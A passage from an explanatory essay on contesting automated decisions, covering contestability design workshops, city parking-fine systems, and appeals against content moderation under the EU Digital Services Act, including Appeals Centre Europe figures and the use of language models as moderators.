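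As of December 2026, no city appears to have implemented all five loops. Amsterdam's objection website comes closest to a working part of the design, but it belongs only to the first loop.

### Testing the agonistic arena on designers

In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink and colleagues tested whether designers could use these ideas. They presented the ideas through a generative metaphor, a comparison that suggests solutions by leading people to see a problem in a particular way. Their metaphor, the agonistic arena, draws on Mouffe's account of agonism and describes a place where opponents can argue productively and reopen earlier decisions.

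The researchers put the metaphor and the loops into an infographic and held five workshops at Dutch design agencies, where they asked 18 designers in total to make Amsterdam's holiday-rental risk score more contestable. The designers sketched for 33 to 55 minutes in each workshop and produced ten designs in total. The researchers then listed the mechanisms in these designs and interpreted the main ones as expressions of three metaphors.

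| Metaphor | What it treats as the problem | Mechanisms in the designs |
|---|---|---|
| Agonistic arena | People have too few chances to dispute decisions | Requests for human review, ways to correct a prediction, checks on neighbours' reports, penalties that fit the circumstances |
| Black box | People cannot see how the system works | Explanations, notifications, public dashboards |
| Sovereign | People fail to coordinate for the common good | A yearly risk assessment of every resident, incentives for considerate renting |

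Only four of the nine mechanisms fit the arena, and the sovereign designs differ from it most. Under one proposal, the city would assess all residents every year and tell them the result, so that nobody would be surprised by a fine. But this would subject everyone to a score that Amsterdam designed only for reported homes and never fully piloted.

The results for the loops are more worrying. Seven of the ten designs included some way to request human intervention, but only two touched on monitoring objections for patterns, and neither developed the idea fully. Only two touched on public participation in policy. The designers had seen all of these in the infographic. They may have had too little time, or may have thought an agency hired to design a website could not change how a council makes policy.

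The study cannot show what effect the metaphor had, because no group of designers worked without it. The same researchers created the infographic, taught the designers how to use it, and interpreted the results. They inferred the black box and the sovereign from the sketches and discussions, and other researchers might have sorted the mechanisms differently.

### Why general frameworks stop short in the street

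General frameworks usually start with a person who knows about a decision and wants to challenge it. A parking fine comes with a letter, but cities make many decisions without notifying the people affected. If a model sends rubbish trucks to other streets, residents see only the uncollected rubbish and may blame the collectors. The decision isn't about any individual resident, so there is no case file to request and no obvious place to object.

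The effects also fall more heavily on some groups and districts. Wrong fines are more likely to affect people who often stop briefly at the kerb, such as parcel couriers and parents taking children to daycare. If a city scans one district daily and another weekly, drivers who park in the same way will receive different numbers of fines. An objection to a single fine would not reveal this pattern, since each fine could be correct. In 2025 someone asked The Hague how many camera cars it used and how often they scanned each district. The municipality extended its deadline for responding, citing the complexity of the request and limited staff.

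A case in Belgium suggests that people may be able to challenge a whole system. A resident of Dilbeek complained about the municipality's permit zone, although the municipality had not processed his data. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Beslissing ten gronde 56/2026* (2026) reports that inspectors found he had a sufficient interest to complain because he lived there and wanted access to the zone. In October 2024, the authority's inspector-general ordered the municipality to suspend the processing. The order came 20 months after the authority had requested the investigation, but it covered the whole system.

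Suppliers make it harder to act on a successful challenge. In Amsterdam, the inspector who reviews the photographs works for the company that runs the parking system. Officials there said that supply contracts typically last three years, and that the city sometimes finds it has left out a requirement and has to wait for the next contract to add it. If the florist's case reveals a flaw, the tax office can cancel her fine at once, but the supplier may have no duty to change the software. A city could avoid this by requiring suppliers to record the reasons for cancelled fines and correct recurring faults during the contract.

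Responsibility is also divided within the city. One office decides objections, another manages the supplier, and the council sets the parking rules. The official who sees the tenth unloading case may only have the authority to cancel it. General advice to give reviewers the power to change a decision doesn't solve this problem, because the florist's reviewer already has that power.

Finally, independent evidence of accuracy can be hard to get. Someone asked the municipality of Groningen for the two latest calibration reports on its scanning system. It replied that it had none, because the system only registers number plates and does not measure anything, and that people check the scanned plates visually. That check may catch a misread plate, but it will not show how often the city fines people who were unloading.

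### What videos and interviews can validate

Speculative designs and interviews are a good way to find obstacles that a framework has missed. Most earlier work on contestability paid little attention to elected councils, supply contracts or the gap between a pilot project and daily use. Officials raised all three after watching a two-minute video. Discovering them by building the rubbish detector first would have been expensive for a city.

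The officials' responses are poor evidence that the loops would correct mistakes, since even unanimous support would have shown only that officials liked the idea. The researchers scripted the video so that residents explain their concerns clearly, officials listen, and every problem leads to an improvement. The officials gave their first impressions, ten of the 17 worked in innovation, and the researchers interviewed no residents.

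Camera cars would allow a proper test, because researchers can often use payment and permit records to establish whether a fine was correct. Several cities could agree to re-examine a random sample of fines every month, including uncontested ones. Half of the cities, chosen at random, would also report patterns in objections to their developers and councils, which would have to respond by a deadline.

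After a year, researchers could compare how much the share of wrong fines had changed in each group. The random samples would also keep differences in how often people object from distorting the results. If two districts each had 100 wrong fines but 40 drivers objected in one and 5 in the other, counting objections would make the first look eight times worse, while a large enough sample would show that they were about the same.

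## Content moderation: appeals at the scale of platforms

Social media companies remove posts, hide comments and suspend accounts by the million. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, according to figures cited in Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Software makes most of these decisions. EU law requires platforms to hear appeals against them, so moderation provides by far the largest record of how compulsory appeals work in practice.

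### A post about an insult

*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses the case of Francie Latour to show how rules against hate speech can silence the people it targets. Latour was shopping for groceries when a man shouted a racist insult at her two young sons. She described the incident on Facebook and repeated the man's words. Within 20 minutes, when only two friends had offered support, Facebook deleted the post and sent her a brief message that it violated the company's standards.

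Imagine that a mother in Lyon writes the same post today and a classifier flags the slur. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives her three ways to learn about the removal and fight it:

- **Article 17** requires a statement of reasons. The platform must tell her which law or rule it applied, on what facts, whether it used automated means, and how she can challenge the removal.
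- **Article 20** lets her complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. If her complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, the platform must restore it. Either way, it owes her a reasoned reply.
- **Article 21** lets her take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body's decision does not bind the platform.

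On paper she is better off than our loan applicant, whose right to contest under the GDPR includes neither stated grounds nor an outside reviewer, but in practice she may not get past the first step. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, often tells suspended users only that they broke "a" guideline. Meta says its explanations comply with the Act. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, followed a link to appeal against the loss of his Facebook account and read that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not sent any. The founder of an arts magazine in Hamburg paid for a subscription that promised access to human support. She reached a person once, but that person could not help, and Meta later deactivated the magazine's account permanently.

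The European Commission had similar concerns and opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In 2025 it provisionally found that users could not effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). They could not attach documents, for instance to prove that a Facebook page was theirs. In November 2026 Meta promised to add a text field and room for up to three files. The company has four months to do so, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Until then, the mother in Lyon may have no proper way to explain that she was quoting someone else.

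### What users make of an appeal

A better appeal form might not improve a user's opinion of the platform. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment in which people contested an unfavourable moderation decision through different kinds of appeal. None of the appeal designs did better than offering no appeal at all on how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decision making, or on how much control they felt they had.

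This is hard to reconcile with the loan experiment, in which a right to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness. The 2021 workshop paper also cites a study of software for distributing goods, in which the chance to contest the result made it seem fairer. One possible explanation is that people's appeals raised objections that a reviewer who can only restore a post cannot address. Besides defending the post, they objected to the platform's goals in moderating content, to automation and to the inconsistency of the whole system.

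Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the appeals that platforms now offer. The closest later work concerns people who report posts. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) surveyed 2,936 Americans in an experiment where they flagged posts through different interfaces. Those who had a text box felt they had more of a voice, and those who saw the platform's guidelines found the process more transparent. Meta's new text field may therefore please users, but the study did not test whether decisions improved.

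For the workshops, Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 33 people from groups that have had trouble with moderation: people of colour, LGBTQ+ users and artists. They met online in nine small groups in June 2020, compared four existing or possible appeal systems, and then designed their own. Their ideas fell under three headings. Some wanted representation, such as a randomly chosen jury or an elected board of users. Others wanted communication, including help making an argument and a moderator they could telephone. The most common wish was for platforms to show more compassion.

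The participants saw problems with their own ideas. They expected juries to outvote minorities, volunteers to be either lazy or extreme, and ordinary users to suffer from looking at disturbing material. One thought that requiring everybody to take part "would probably crash the social media". Several doubted that a platform would pay for enough moderators. The organisers had asked them to assume that the platform supported their designs, which leaves out the obstacle they worried about most. The workshops show what some users want, but nobody built the designs to see whether they would work.

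For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. Participants broadly agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, transparent and sensitive to context, among other things. Blackwell blames the failure to provide it partly on poor treatment of moderators, too little spending on safety and the pressure of global scale. If Blackwell is right, clearer principles would not help much.

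### Whether a person has to read the complaint

Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not "solely on the basis of automated means". Griffin and Stallman argue that this does not require a person to read each complaint. Under a recital of the Act, complaint-handling *systems* should be subject to human review, which could mean supervising the software as a whole.

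They also think reading every complaint would be a bad idea. Poorly paid moderators with quotas tend to approve whatever the software has done. They think it would be better for well-trained experts to examine representative samples of decisions and use the mistakes they find to improve the system. Someone who loses an entire account should still be able to talk to a person.

Platforms can review every appeal briefly, but probably can't give each one a full hearing. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed against 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each and worked 1,600 hours a year, about 1,700 reviewers could have handled two years of appeals. Facebook alone has some 15,000 moderators worldwide. At the 45 minutes our bank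 allowed for an appeal, however, platforms would have needed about 39,000 reviewers for these appeals alone.

The text of Article 20(6) is also less favourable to Griffin and Stallman than the recital, because it applies to the decision each complainant receives. Sampling would improve the classifier, which is the better way to reduce errors, but the mother in Lyon would get a considered answer only if her post was in the sample. Letting software grant appeals and leaving only rejections to people, as suggested earlier for the bank, would not help much either. Platforms reverse 30 per cent of appealed decisions, so reviewers would still have to read at least 70 per cent of the complaints, unless the software granted more appeals than platforms do now.

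### Taking the dispute outside

If the platform rejects her complaint, she can go to a dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It is free for users and checks whether the platform followed its own policies, with some reference to human rights. A grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board paid for its launch, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. That might make Facebook users suspicious, although the centre often rules against Meta and openly criticises it.

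Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, and made about 10,300 decisions.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

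Headlines about dispute bodies need care because the rate at which these bodies overturn platforms depends on whether defaults are counted. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), more than three-quarters of the centre's first 1,500 decisions overturned the platform, but that figure included defaults, which are cases the centre could not review. In the cases it could review, the centre disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. Counting defaults as wins would raise that figure to 88 per cent.

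A default win does little for the user, because the decision is not based on a review of her post and the platform may ignore it. Defaults are most common for suspended accounts, where people have most to lose. Meta faced more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspensions on Facebook and Instagram and supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. The platforms either say they cannot find the material or send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Because the platforms largely control which cases the centre can review, even the 59 per cent may not represent the disputes it receives.

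The centre made nearly 1,800 decisions about removed posts like the one in Lyon. It saw the content in just under 600 of them and overturned the removal in about half. Disputes of all kinds took it 65 days on average to decide. It often does not learn whether platforms comply. Experience varies by company. Walsroder Zeitung's *Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert* (2026) reports in its headline that TikTok cooperates and Meta stonewalls.

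Few failed appeals reach the centre. Platforms upheld roughly 115 million of their own decisions on internal appeal in about two years, or 58 million a year. That is about 4,700 failed appeals for every eligible dispute at the centre. The comparison is rough because the Commission's total covers more platforms than the centre does, and other dispute bodies also hear cases.

### What a reversal rate measures

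As with insurance denials, the Commission's 30 per cent figure covers only the decisions that people appealed, so it cannot be read as the share of all decisions that platforms get wrong.

Let r be the share of appeals that succeed, and let k be how many times likelier people are to appeal against a wrong removal than against a right one. If reviewers never make mistakes, the share of all removals that are wrong is

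r ÷ (r + k(1 − r))

With r at 0.30, the result depends heavily on k.

| Likelihood of appeal after a wrong removal, compared with a right one | Share of all removals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 4% |
| Three times as high | 13% |
| The same | 30% |
| Half as high | 46% |

People who know they broke a rule may not bother to appeal, which would make k large. But k would be small if spammers automatically appeal every decision while confused teenagers give up. We cannot tell from the Commission's figures which effect is stronger.

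Reviewers also make mistakes. If they just repeated the classifier's verdicts, the reversal rate would be close to zero however many removals were wrong. A falling rate could mean that the platform has improved its software, made its reviewers stricter or received weaker appeals. To find the error rate, someone has to check a random sample of all removals, including uncontested ones, much as Griffin and Stallman recommend.

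The same problem affects decisions to leave posts up. The centre reviewed roughly 1,400 cases in which platforms had left up content reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platforms in 70 per cent of them. Euronews (2026) took this to show that platforms are "systematically failing" to enforce their policies. That may be true, but campaign groups chose and submitted many of these posts because they thought them clear violations. The figure therefore shows that platforms often reject good complaints, but it can't be used to estimate how much hate speech they miss.

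### A court that chooses its cases

Meta created and funded the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews its decisions. Users can ask the Board to hear a case once they have used up Meta's own appeals, but it accepts only a few. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post, but not its advice on policy. The rules at stake are Meta's Community Standards, which Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board* describes as a body of "laws" for more than two billion users.

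The Board has ruled on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook and on how far Meta should trust the London police about the dangers of certain music. A shopper's post about a slur has almost no chance of being chosen. If the Board did choose a case about quoted slurs, though, its advice could lead Meta to change the rule for everyone, which no ordinary reviewer can do. Douek (2019) saw the Board's proper role in roughly this way, arguing that it could expose blind spots in how Facebook makes its rules and reason in public about disputed cases so that people might accept rules they dislike.

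Whether it has done this is disputed. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* criticises a preference for "performative governance" and argues that public belief in the Board's legitimacy is a poor sign of success. This criticism resembles Abiri's worry about theatrical appeals. A fairer test would be whether Meta makes fewer similar mistakes after a ruling. Griffin and Stallman doubt that detailed precedents can help much here, because platforms constantly revise their rules for new situations.

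### Language models as moderators

In January 2025 Meta said it had begun using language models for a second opinion before removing some posts. In March 2026 it announced a wider move to AI systems, with people playing a central role only in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against a deactivated account. Meta did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether a person is certain to check each appeal, and how an appeal can work if the system that suspended an account also judges the complaint.

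A language model may well suit the case in Lyon. A simple filter detects only the slur, whereas a language model can recognise that a mother is reporting what a stranger said to her children, and can take her explanation into account. However, the model used for appeals may make the same mistakes as the one that removed the post. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 removals are wrong. If the appeal model upholds every correct removal but restores only 1,000 of the wrongly removed posts, it is right in 96 per cent of cases but leaves four in five mistakes in place. A platform should therefore report how often its appeal model corrects the first model's errors, as well as its overall accuracy.

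Language models also make appeals easier to write. That could help people who struggle to explain their case, as some of the workshop participants wanted. But it could also let a spammer send thousands of plausible explanations, and reviewers would then learn less from the new text field.

### What restoring a post cannot repair

General frameworks for contestability mostly assume that a decision can be delayed or that a late correction is still worth having. When a mother posts about an insult from the night before, most of her readers see the post within a day or two, so a decision after 65 days comes too late to bring her any support. Late corrections are sometimes still useful. Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who turned to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March. Restoring the photograph was still worthwhile after three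 months, but restoring an invitation to a protest that late would not be. Longer hearings would add to the delay, while faster ones leave less time to consider context.

Vague rules cause a different problem, since a reviewer asked whether a post amounts to "hateful conduct" has to decide how much quotation, irony or reclaimed language the rule allows. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than in response to reports of illegal content. Appeals Centre Europe mainly checks whether a platform followed its policies, so users have little chance of winning against a policy that is clear but unfair.

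When a platform demotes a post, showing it to fewer people, the user may not notice. The Act requires a statement of reasons for demotion, but a user who never receives one sees only that fewer people responded, perhaps because the post did not interest them. Platforms have also demoted material that comes close to breaking a rule without doing so. They could argue that Article 17 does not apply to such material, since it concerns content they consider illegal or contrary to their terms. In Brazil, where the Act has no force, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva says that he was among those whose reach Meta reduced before the election he won in October 2026. Outsiders can hardly check such a claim. Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about demotion only since March 2026.

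A post can harm someone other than its author. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit organisation reported hundreds of racist comments on Instagram, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys, but Instagram left them up. By the time the centre published its report, it had reviewed 20 of the comments and disagreed with Meta about every one, yet several remained online. Article 20 lets people who report a post contest a decision to keep it, and such cases made up 39 per cent of the centre's eligible disputes. Under the Act's preamble, users can also ask an organisation to complain for them.

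Most frameworks are built around a single decision subject, but in content moderation two people can want opposite outcomes. If a platform removes a comment after a complaint, the comment's author can appeal in turn. This makes default decisions particularly awkward. In about 1,100 cases where a platform had left a post up and did not supply it to the centre, the centre ruled for the person who complained. If the platforms had complied, they would have removed posts that no independent reviewer had judged. A default decision that restores a user's own holiday photograph carries less risk for others.

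### Fifty million reversals

Platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions since the Act took effect, far more than any design study has covered. A duty to hear appeals, backed by the threat of fines, can evidently operate at this scale without a validated framework for contestability or evidence of which kind of appeal works best.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the Act. Facebook already let people appeal against some removals in 2018, and the Commission's total does not show how many decisions platforms would have reversed anyway, how long people waited, or how many wrong removals nobody contested. The workshop paper describes the case of Lance Brown Eyes, one of many Native Americans whose accounts Facebook suspended because its software mistook their surnames for false ones. Facebook let him use his name again but continued to suspend others, and it changed the process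 only after the users went to the press. Many of the fifty million reversals could likewise have corrected individual decisions without fixing what caused the errors.

The Act settles some things that the design frameworks leave open, including when a platform must reverse a decision and who can review it next. It is vaguer about time, requiring platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner without setting a deadline or specifying how long a reviewer should spend on each one. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* offers a more specific checklist. To get full marks, a company must tell users when and how they can appeal, how long it will take, and what software and human moderators each do, and must publish the results. These standards only cover disclosure, so a company could get full marks by accurately describing a poor process.

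Enforcement has been slow even on simple points. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta will cut the number of clicks needed to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two. The Commission took 31 months from opening its case to secure this change, along with the text field and the three attachments. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has recorded more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year, asks who will examine the attachments, what part automation will play, and how soon Meta must lift a wrongful suspension. According to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), the commitments leave these questions open. The Commission says that closing this part of the case does not mean it has found Meta's system fully compliant.
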